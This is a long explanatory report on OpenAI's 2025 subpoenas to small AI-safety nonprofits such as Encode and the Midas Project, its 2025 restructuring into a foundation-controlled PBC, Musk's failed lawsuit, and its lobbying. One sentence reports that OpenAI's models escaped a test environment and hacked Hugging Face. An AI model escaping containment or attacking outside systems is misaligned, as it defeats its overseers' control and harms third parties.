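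Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the final version of SB 53 offered a clearer path to harmonising California's standards with federal ones, which was an improvement from OpenAI's point of view. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes California's and New York's AI laws as largely reflecting the company's preferences, after substantial input from its lobbyists. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken the California bill. He and Lehane therefore agree that OpenAI tried to change the bill, but not on whether the changes were good.

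### The case against OpenAI

Calvin conceded in his thread that one could perhaps argue OpenAI had acted in good faith if it had only sent a subpoena to Encode's corporate address, asking about its funders and any contact with Musk. Johnston also had no objection to a question about Musk. Both objected to everything OpenAI added to that question.

The breadth of the requests alone is weak evidence of intimidation, because lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. The request about SB 53 is better evidence, because OpenAI was trying to change that bill and it had little connection to Musk's lawsuit.

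The judge allowed OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk to go ahead in August, and according to Kwon, discovery had closed by 10 October. Any company with that timetable would have been sending subpoenas in late summer, whatever the legislature was doing, so the timing is less damning than it looks. But the timetable doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted documents about the bill. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that OpenAI's reply didn't explain it either. He added that some of the messages involved former OpenAI employees, and that the bill was partly about protecting whistleblowers.

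Kwon's reply made this problem worse for OpenAI. He wrote that the company had "been asking for some time" who was funding Encode's efforts "connected to both this lawsuit and SB53", then immediately said that the matter was not about SB 53. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI had long wanted to know who was paying for the campaign for the bill, the request probably reflected a real interest of the company, not just a lawyer's careless drafting.

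The visit to Calvin's home is the most vivid part of the story, but it is among the weaker evidence of intimidation because delivering a subpoena in person is normal. Kwon mentioned attempts to arrange a time, which may have been the strange calls that Calvin described to the Standard. If so, Calvin had some warning, though he may not have understood what the calls were about.

OpenAI's decision to subpoena Calvin personally needs more explanation than the use of a deputy to serve the subpoena, and Kwon did not explain it in his posts. Calvin was Encode's lawyer. The law protects much of what a lawyer writes to a client, so he was an awkward person to ask for every message about a bill Encode was sponsoring. OpenAI could have asked Encode first and pursued Calvin's own messages only if Encode's answer was inadequate.

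The critics also said that OpenAI could have asked them. Johnston told Kwon that Midas would have been happy to say it had no money from Musk "if you asked a single time". Kwon claimed to have been asking for some time, which may be true of Encode, but he gave no dates or examples. OpenAI did ask CANI about its funders, in a letter from its lawyer Ann O'Leary months before the dispute became public. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives in person that it had no link to Musk, but OpenAI still subpoenaed it.

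An informal answer would have been less useful to OpenAI than a legal one, because an email from a critic is not sworn evidence. Still, a short letter would have taken OpenAI little effort, and a clear denial might have let it narrow its demands. Its failure to send one to Midas suggests indifference to how a subpoena affects a one-person organisation rather than a wish to frighten it.

### Kwon's defence

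Kwon first cited the amicus brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funders. He wrote that a safety organisation siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said this was ridiculous because most people in AI safety were sceptical of OpenAI's plan.

Michael Page, the former litigator, said that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that it was "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena Delaware's attorney general next, since she had filed one in the same case. The comparison isn't exact, because she took no position on the injunction and Encode supported part of Musk's request. But it shows that the brief cannot have been OpenAI's whole reason for subpoenaing Encode.

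OpenAI had also subpoenaed groups that had filed nothing, so Encode's brief could not be the reason for those subpoenas. When Johnston raised this, Kwon justified the subpoenas more broadly, writing that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised questions about funding and coordination.

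This argument was much weaker. In his first post, Kwon had relied on something Encode did in court. Now he relied on other groups having reached the same conclusion as Musk, which would be true of anyone who publicly criticised the restructuring. Page said that Encode, LASST, Midas and Ekō had all publicly criticised Musk as well, and Johnston recalled that Midas had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

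Johnston also replied that his group was 19 months old, which puts its founding at about March 2024. That was before news of the restructuring plan broke but close to the time of Musk's first lawsuit. Kwon could point to the timing, but it was only a coincidence. Many people were founding AI policy groups in those years, and OpenAI has never published anything that connects Midas with Musk.

Kwon was more accurate in saying that subpoenas are a normal way to gather facts and do not accuse the recipient of anything. He added that they don't "carry penalties", which is misleading, because a court can punish a recipient who ignores one. He also said that a group without relevant information could "simply respond that way". Encode could give that answer to the requests about Musk, but not to those about SB 53, on which it obviously had many documents.

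His remaining points were about OpenAI's general attitude to regulation. The company had been among the first to sign the European code, it let American and British government institutes test its models, and it had told employees they were free to support SB 1047 publicly. These are to OpenAI's credit, but a company that welcomes some regulation can still misuse a subpoena against people who want more.

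### What outside lawyers made of it

Lawyers outside the case disagreed about how to interpret OpenAI's conduct. Ray Seilie argued that a company bent on harassment would have demanded a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath. OpenAI asked the groups only for documents. His point is fair, since a deposition is more unpleasant for the person questioned. But a deposition normally lasts no more than a day, whereas searching months of email and paying a lawyer to review it could take a small group much longer.

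Sean Eskovitz considered the requests too broad. James Grimmelmann of Cornell criticised them more strongly, telling Field that this approach might be appropriate in litigation "between behemoths like X and Openai" but was "really oppressive" when used on nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees, and compared the subpoenas to Musk's ruinous lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

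Grimmelmann's suggestion about fees is a practical test of motive. A company that only wanted the information would lose little by paying for it, and a court that ordered the groups to comply might have made OpenAI cover significant costs anyway. OpenAI is not known to have offered to pay, but most litigants don't, so the lack of a known offer suggests ordinary aggressive litigation at least as much as malice.

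Timothy Lee, a journalist, wrote that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had "never heard of a company behaving like this". He called OpenAI's tactics "scorched-earth". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that the term was extremely hyperbolic. Ngo had a point, because OpenAI did not sue the nonprofits and, as far as anyone knows, let the matter drop when Encode objected. Lee's argument was stronger when he asked more narrowly whether companies routinely answer a nonprofit's amicus brief with questions about its funding and "barely related lobbying activities". None of the lawyers who commented seems to have said that this is routine.

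### Current and former staff

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, shared Calvin's thread and wrote that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career by saying so. He said he was speaking for himself and that his views on SB 53 were a separate matter. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with what was already public. He said it should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

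Achiam compared the episode to OpenAI's crisis over agreements that had barred departing employees from criticising the company, which former employee Daniel Kokotajlo exposed in 2024. He recalled that colleagues had then accepted that the agreements were a mistake and corrected it. He concluded that OpenAI could lose public trust if it even seemed to put "the little guy in our crosshairs". He warned that the use of power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, and said his posts were his challenge to this one.

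Achiam was committed to OpenAI and shared its view of Musk, but he still found the subpoenas hard to defend. He did not claim to know why the company sent them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody who worked there knew this sort of thing was going on.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had tried to remove Altman in 2023, said employees sometimes asked her how she now saw the company. She praised some of its safety work, such as its research on monitoring how models reason, but criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Her praise makes it harder to attribute her criticism to her old quarrel with OpenAI's leadership alone.

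The dispute also helped Musk, whom OpenAI had accused of harassing it through the courts. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote that only OpenAI could make him sympathise with Musk. OpenAI had wanted to show that its critics were helping Musk, its rival, but its subpoenas probably helped him more than Encode's brief had, at least in public opinion.

### Did OpenAI mean to intimidate its critics?

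Calvin gave two explanations for the subpoenas that are hard to reconcile. In September he said OpenAI's leaders were in a paranoid bubble, which implies that they sincerely believed Musk was behind their critics. In October he said they used Musk as a pretext, which implies that they didn't believe it. Calvin had known about the SB 53 request since August, so a new discovery can't explain the change. He may have been more guarded while the bill was pending. It is also possible that some people at OpenAI believed the theory and others found it convenient.

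There is decent evidence that at least some of them believed it. OpenAI's lawyers treated a house owned by a company called Tesla Place as a clue, and their reliance on such a weak clue is easier to explain as real suspicion than as a calculated excuse. Al-Sibai reports that O'Leary also suspected backers of Anthropic such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. There would have been little reason to include them if the suspicions were only a pretext based on Musk's lawsuit.

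But sincere suspicion of Musk does not explain requests that had nothing to do with him. Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he doubted that this was any better. This theory plausibly explains the original drafting of the requests. It is less plausible as a full account, because Kwon could have said that the lawyers had gone too far, but instead he published the requests as proof that OpenAI had behaved properly. As thezvi argued, an apology at that point would have made the episode look much more like an accident.

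Calvin also brought up Lehane's reputation, quoting someone who had worked with Lehane on a campaign and had told the New Yorker that "the goal was intimidation". This remark is about Lehane's earlier work. Nobody has shown that he chose the recipients of the subpoenas or helped write them, so the remark justifies asking about his role but isn't evidence of what it was.

OpenAI's choice of recipients doesn't reveal a clear motive either. The Tech Oversight Project had published *The OpenAI Files* jointly with Midas, but by 20 October it had not reported receiving a subpoena. Whether OpenAI wanted to silence its critics or look for evidence of Musk's funding, it would have had as much reason to pursue one publisher as the other.

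OpenAI's instructions to its law firm would settle much of this dispute, but communications between lawyers and clients are confidential, so the instructions will probably never become public. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted to know more about its critics than the lawsuit required, but it does not establish that anyone at the company intended to frighten them.

The evidence that people felt intimidated is stronger than the evidence that anyone intended to intimidate them. Zeff wrote that many of the nonprofit leaders he contacted in the week after Calvin's thread would speak only anonymously, to spare their groups from retaliation. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic that same week of stoking fear to win favourable regulation, so some of those leaders may have been more worried about the government than about OpenAI. But their insistence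 on anonymity is still telling, because their job is to criticise AI companies in public.

The groups that spoke openly are a misleading sample, because a group that had quietly dropped its criticism of OpenAI would not have announced it on X. Encode carried on with SB 53 and won. Johnston wrote that the attempt to intimidate Midas "didn't work", though he thought it might have if he had been "a bit more green". Calvin admitted to the Standard that if the aim had been to make Encode's work harder, the effort had had some success.

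The demands may also have worried people who never received one. Midas had spoken in confidence to former OpenAI employees, and it held private information about people who had signed its open letter. Some of Calvin's messages about SB 53 were also with former employees. OpenAI does not appear to have obtained any of this material, but a source who read about the subpoenas that October would still have had reason to hesitate before writing to either group again.

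### OpenAI's later response

OpenAI has not publicly apologised for the subpoenas, disowned the SB 53 request or announced a change in how it deals with nonprofits in litigation. It did not comment in time for Field's article. After NBC News reported on 15 October that at least seven groups had received subpoenas, OpenAI complained privately to the broadcaster. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, found that the complaint was about the reporter's funding, not the reporting. The reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story.

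NBC News added a disclosure to the article. The article should have had one from the start, because readers would want to know that a subject of the story helped fund the reporter's fellowship. Even so, OpenAI had again answered criticism by asking who paid for it. The company declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

Encode was cautious as well. The dispute brought it more attention than it had ever had, and Revanur had to decide how hard to push back against a company she would be negotiating with for years, Qureshi (2026) writes in the introduction to an interview with her. Qureshi calls her choice strategic restraint.

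OpenAI's lobbying changed in 2026. It endorsed an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of AI developers, which went further than California's SB 53. Calvin told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised and that this looked like "a deliberate reset", perhaps because the company had realised that some of its earlier approach was not working. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing and to improve their security. The request came a month after its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

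The hacking incident is a more obvious explanation for that request than regret about how OpenAI had treated the law's sponsor. OpenAI could also have changed its mind about the law without changing its mind about the subpoenas, and Kwon's October 2025 posts remain its fullest public explanation of them.

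## The completed restructuring, Musk's defeat and new clashes, October 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI gave formal notice of its final restructuring plan on 10 October 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Calvin published his thread about the subpoenas the same day. OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October. The plan Encode had opposed in court would have ended the charity's control of the business, but OpenAI had dropped that part in May. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then spent months negotiating what that control would consist of.

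### Why OpenAI kept nonprofit control

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that it had dropped its plan to end nonprofit control of the business. The business would still become a PBC, and investors and staff would still move to ordinary shares with no cap on profits. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors.

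Board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the board made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general more credit, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta without mentioning campaigners.

The attorneys general had more leverage than Encode. Either of them could have gone to court to stop the deal, while Encode could only file a brief in someone else's case. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before Encode filed its brief, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal.

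Campaigners have claimed a larger part. Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, speaks for the coalition that petitioned Bonta in April 2025. The timing gives the claim some support, since OpenAI reversed course less than four weeks after the petition. But one of Bonta's lawyers had already written to OpenAI about its charitable assets in December 2024, so the petition did not start his inquiry. Officially, the petition did not persuade OpenAI either. Ten days after announcing that it had heard from civic leaders, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions".

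Musk may also have contributed. The judge's ruling in March made it riskier to end nonprofit control before a trial, and Musk's takeover bid gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen the charity's position. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from that February that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. The charity ended up with powers of this kind, so what looks like a concession to critics may have begun partly as a defence against Musk.

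Several of the final terms resemble what Encode and its allies had asked for, but this is weak evidence of their influence because everyone was working from the same charter and Delaware law. The attorneys general probably found it easier to press a large employer with a broad public campaign behind them. Nobody has produced a document showing that Encode's brief, or any other single intervention, changed a particular term.

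### What the attorneys general obtained

The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls the company OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta's office signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection the next day. The conditions in the two documents are nearly identical.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure since 28 October 2025 |
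|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The charity's board ran the company itself | By default, the shareholders | The foundation |
| Directors' duty on safety and security | Mission first | Balance the mission against other interests | Consider only the mission |
| Directors' duty on everything else | Mission first | Balance | Balance |
| Charity's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
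| Power to cancel all equity for safety | Yes, according to Altman | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The most important term required OpenAI to write an exception to the usual balancing rule for PBCs into the company's certificate of incorporation. Under this exception, directors deciding a safety or security issue must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The foundation also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can halt a release even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors.

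Some less noticed terms are also strong. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. He can hire experts to study such a change at the foundation's expense.

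This arrangement gives Bonta time to go to court but no veto, and OpenAI has accepted that a San Francisco court will settle disputes about the agreement. He also had reasons unrelated to charity law to want a deal. OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California, and the memorandum discusses at length the jobs and tax revenue that the company brings to the state.

### The directors' duty to the public

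The foundation's directors still owe their duties to the mission and to the public as its beneficiaries, and the attorneys general can still enforce those duties, although the brief attached to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) had warned that the directors' duty to humanity would "evaporate". On safety, the company's directors face a stricter rule than Encode expected.

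Not For Private Gain's statement is the closest thing to Encode's own verdict on the result. Calvin signed it for Encode, and Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had signed Encode's brief, signed for LASST. The signatories called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also a substantial improvement on the original plan.

They disliked the limits of the safety rule. It covers everything the safety committee decides, but the committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published. Many decisions could count as either safety or commercial decisions, such as bringing a launch forward by a month to beat a competitor. The directors will usually decide which it is, and if they call it commercial, they may weigh shareholders' interests again.

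Not For Private Gain particularly criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. This gap matters in the dispute over SB 53 because when OpenAI asks a governor to accept a federal agreement in place of state safety requirements, its directors can argue that the request is a business decision about regulation, even though it affects safety.

### The lost and surviving safeguards

One of the two safeguards that Encode had predicted would disappear has survived, at least on paper. The company must publish OpenAI's charter as the principles it will follow, including the promise to help a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the charter was "one of the key concessions".

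Not For Private Gain argued that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't. But the safety rule may give the promise more force than its critics allow. If directors treated a dangerous race to AGI as a safety issue, the rule would forbid them to consider the cost to shareholders of dropping out. This is a plausible answer to Encode's question about how a company with investors could legally keep such a promise. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's directors would ever decide that a competitor deserved their help.

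Encode was right about the power to cancel all equity, which seems to be gone. Neither attorney general listed it among the conditions, and OpenAI's *Our structure* says all shareholders now own the same type of traditional stock.

The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI, which Encode's brief had mentioned only in general terms. Under the old structure, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Both limits have ended. The foundation can still block an unsafe release, but it no longer has a separate right to decide that AGI should not be a commercial product. *Not For Private Gain* called this a "poignant loss", though it conceded that such a right would be hard to combine with a stock market listing.

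### The price of control

Encode had argued that the charity should not sell its control over AGI at any price. Altman answered in May that the restructuring was "not a sale". He was right in a narrow sense, because the foundation kept the power to choose the company's directors. But it gave up direct management of the business and its claim to profits above the caps in return for shares.

Bonta accepted that these things could have a price. His agreement depends on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity, the kind of test Encode had wanted to rule out. The 26% stake was far larger than the $30 billion reported in January 2025, when investors were discussing a valuation of $340 billion. But it is hard to judge whether the price was fair, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps and nobody outside the company can calculate what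 the charity's claim above them was worth.

Musk's $97.4 billion bid would have been about 29% of a company worth $340 billion, slightly more than the share the foundation received. The two are hard to compare, however, because Musk also wanted control. The foundation kept control and also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

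Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant could make the foundation favour speed over caution. The incentive is real but probably weaker than that suggests. According to OpenAI, the number of extra shares depends on the share price after 15 years, so the foundation gains from a high price in 2040, not from reaching it early. It would lose the reward if a catastrophe happened before then. It still has much more to gain from commercial success than a charity that only regulated the company would.

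Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, said the shares gave the foundation direct access to major resources. He announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks, but gave no timetable. The foundation reportedly held $167 billion at the end of 2025 and had made about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it owned. The first year is a poor guide to its generosity, because it had owned its new shares for only two months and can't spend them without selling them. But OpenAI's original plan had offered the public a rich charity, and most of the money has not yet been given out.

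### Two boards with almost the same members

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement had many weaknesses. The largest is probably the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. When the deal closed, all eight of the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. OpenAI had a year to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board.

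The foundation's main power is to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Because the two boards overlap, most of the foundation's directors would have to judge their own work and decide whether to dismiss themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

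That isn't quite fair to the board of November 2023, which dismissed Altman, although the outcome supports Weissman's larger point. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the company is doing, while a separate board of part-time outsiders could easily be left uninformed. But Kolter's position suggests a better solution. He has full access to the company's meetings without owing any duty to its shareholders, and OpenAI could have given more of his colleagues the same position.

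The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem with annual training for directors who serve on both boards, reminding them that their duties are to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. The company's board also decides which of its members count as independent. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. It also called for the safety committee to have full-time staff, because a few part-time directors could hardly supervise a company with thousands of employees.

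### The Class N shares

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, called Class N, and not through its 26% stake. Class N shares let it appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval, as the holder of these shares, to change its mission, sell important assets or create other stock that can vote for directors.

This separation lets the foundation keep control as its financial stake shrinks. By 2026 its stake had fallen to about 22.5%, and Microsoft's had fallen from 27% to 23.3%. The foundation kept its right to appoint directors, and would keep it even after selling all its ordinary shares.

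The foundation's right to dismiss directors is less secure, because it isn't exclusive. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the deal closed, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their combined shares to do this against the foundation's wishes. At the lower stake, they would need about 86%. That would still take broad agreement among investors, employees and Microsoft, and the foundation would choose the replacements. Even so, a director might have to consider the risk of removal before putting the mission first at great cost to shareholders.

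Under California's agreement, the foundation's board could also choose to give up the Class N shares, subject to the 21 days' notice for a change of control. Encode had wanted a court to bar any sale of control, but this arrangement only makes a sale slower and more visible.

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its first papers for a stock market listing, and the coalition that had petitioned Bonta turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. According to Bracy, the coalition argued that investors would be buying into a company whose controlling shareholder is legally bound to put a mission ahead of the share price, and whose certificate does not define the "safety and security decisions" that the foundation can make. The coalition asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed these risks.

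This argument is in some tension with Weissman's, because investors have little to fear from the foundation's control if that control is illusory. Both can be right, since the foundation has strong powers on paper and a board that may never want to use them. Investors would need to know whether to expect the board to use those powers, so the request for disclosure is sensible on either view.

Bracy also reported that Bonta's office, answering a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. This means that California had not ended its investigation when it signed the agreement, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the agreement.

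### Musk's trial

The agreement with California expressly left other lawsuits unaffected. A day after the restructuring closed, Toberoff promised to continue Musk's lawsuit and said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct up to $150 billion to a charitable trust, remedies that could have gone further than anything Encode had asked for.

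The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Another of Musk's lawyers, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI was like a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman repeated OpenAI's account of the 2017 talks and said Musk had sued only after he had a competing company.

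On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide his allegations.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so he had to show that he discovered the breach, or that it became complete, after early August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk said the breach came in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the profit caps. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground, because the two sides disputed facts that a jury could resolve.

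Musk's date was always hard to defend, because Altman had sent him the capped-profit plan in March 2019 and was still describing that structure as OpenAI's current one in May 2025.

The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently. She adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

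Both sides then overstated what the jury had decided. Savitt, for OpenAI, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jury had made no finding about OpenAI's mission. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality", in a post reported by the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), and insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, which the jury had not found either. Time limits also serve a serious purpose in a case like this, because by 2026 thousands of employees and investors had relied on the structure Musk was attacking.

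The main consequence for Encode was that no court decided whether the restructuring was compatible with OpenAI's charitable purpose. The judge had called Musk's chances a toss-up in March 2025, and the trial did not settle the question. Only the attorneys general are now well placed to raise it, and they have agreed not to object as long as OpenAI's information was accurate and the company keeps its promises.

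Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, The Decoder (2026) reported. The appeal seems unlikely to succeed, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact supported by substantial evidence. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling from the Ninth Circuit. The jury did not decide OpenAI's counterclaims about Musk's bid and his alleged campaign of harassment, and there was no known judgment on them either. Those counterclaims had been the best legal reason for asking nonprofits about Musk.

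### Ballot measures and lobbying in 2026

Encode next clashed with OpenAI over a California ballot initiative on child safety and AI that OpenAI had proposed. Encode opposed it together with Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children. OpenAI had dropped the initiative by February 2026.

The use of a ballot initiative mattered as well as its content, because the California legislature usually cannot amend a law passed by initiative without voters' approval. A company that writes a successful initiative can settle the rules for its own products for years, and even an unsuccessful initiative can help it bargain with legislators. Groups such as Encode, which do most of their work in the legislature, would lose much of their influence if rules were set this way. OpenAI's retreat suited Encode, but there is no good evidence that Encode's opposition was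 decisive. Sponsors drop initiatives for many reasons, including cost and the prospect of an acceptable bill.

The restructuring agreement was of little help in this dispute because it set no standard for adequate protection. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", but Bonta had no way to judge from the agreement whether those measures were enough.

In the same month Alexander Oldham withdrew his two proposed AI measures for the California ballot and blamed pressure from OpenAI. His complaint resembles Encode's. A company is entitled to campaign against a measure that would affect it and to ask who is behind it, so whether the accusation is fair depends on what OpenAI did. Oldham also faced an obstacle unrelated to OpenAI, since California requires more than half a million valid signatures to put a proposed law to a vote.

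Encode continued to criticise OpenAI's lobbying in the states during 2026, though Calvin welcomed the company's support for the Illinois audit bill. The new structure gives the foundation a way to intervene in that lobbying. Its directors could ask the company's board to justify a position on a safety bill and replace members who had no good answer, although most of the directors also sit on that board.

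## What the episode showed about money and power

OpenAI was far richer than the small groups it subpoenaed, though the size of the gap depends on what one counts.

| | OpenAI | Its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, October 2025 | Thousands | Encode: three full-time. Midas: one |
| Money raised or received, 2024 | $6.6 billion in a single funding round | Midas: less than $75,000 |
| Federal lobbying, April to June 2025 | $620,000 | Encode: $50,000 |
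| In-house federal lobbyists, 2025 | Four (third quarter) | Encode: two (second quarter) |
| Lawyers handling the subpoenas, 2025 | A commercial law firm | Encode: outside lawyers working for free |

OpenAI raised more than 88,000 times as much in that round as Midas received all year. Investors meant most of the money for computing power, so the ratio exaggerates how much OpenAI could spend on a dispute with nonprofits. Still, legal fees that were negligible for OpenAI would be a significant expense for Midas.

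OpenAI spent only about 12 times as much as Encode on federal lobbying. Encode's filing with the U.S. Senate (2025) covers work on the annual defence bill, a law on sexual images online and a proposal to override state AI laws. OpenAI's figure for the same months comes from Ithildin, an unofficial compilation of public records, and the size of OpenAI's in-house team comes from Legis1.

Both sides then spent more on lobbying. Encode hired an outside lobbying firm in September 2025, and Congress.wiki lists $90,000 over three filings. OpenAI spent just under $3 million in 2025, about 70% more than the year before, according to an analysis by the campaign group Issue One, summarised in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and Meta $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic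 outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent far more than Encode but much less than the largest technology companies.

These totals leave out state lobbying, which matters because Encode and OpenAI clashed over SB 53 in California. KQED reported in 2025 that OpenAI had hired lobbyists in Sacramento for the first time, to oppose AI bills.

### What a subpoena costs each side

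OpenAI's lawyers could write one set of requests, adapt it for each group and pay someone to deliver it. Each recipient then had to find out what it was required to do, search its files if it meant to comply, and have a lawyer read what it found. Midas and Johnston received two subpoenas of 15 pages each. Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told Field that full answers would be "quite expensive", and that asking a judge to cancel the subpoenas would cost about as much.

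Encode avoided most of that expense by finding lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Ninth Circuit had treated $20,000 as a significant expense for Legal Voice, and a bill of that size would have equaled more than a quarter of Midas's 2024 income.

Even with free lawyers, a subpoenaed group loses staff time. Calvin was negotiating the last changes to SB 53 when he had to deal with the subpoenas. A company with thousands of staff can assign some of them to work only on a lawsuit.

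Encode sent a written objection, the cheapest way to respond. Johnston did not learn that he didn't have to produce everything until he had found a lawyer and talked to other recipients. A group without those contacts might have spent weeks gathering documents that no judge would have made it hand over.

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance for Midas, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston told Field.

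A group that publishes accusations against rich companies may need insurance to survive a libel suit, even one it would win. Without it, the group has a reason to leave out claims that it believes but would struggle to defend in court. It is less clear how much OpenAI contributed to the watchdog's trouble getting insurance. A one-person group might have been hard to insure anyway, and only one insurer is known to have mentioned the dispute when refusing coverage. OpenAI probably did not foresee the problem, and dropping the subpoenas might not have fixed it, because insurers can still ask about past legal trouble.

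The subpoenas also put Midas's sources at risk. If Midas had handed over its notes for *The OpenAI Files*, OpenAI would have learned which former employees had helped, and no later ruling could have undone that. The sources could not object themselves without revealing their names, so they depended on a group with one employee to protect them.

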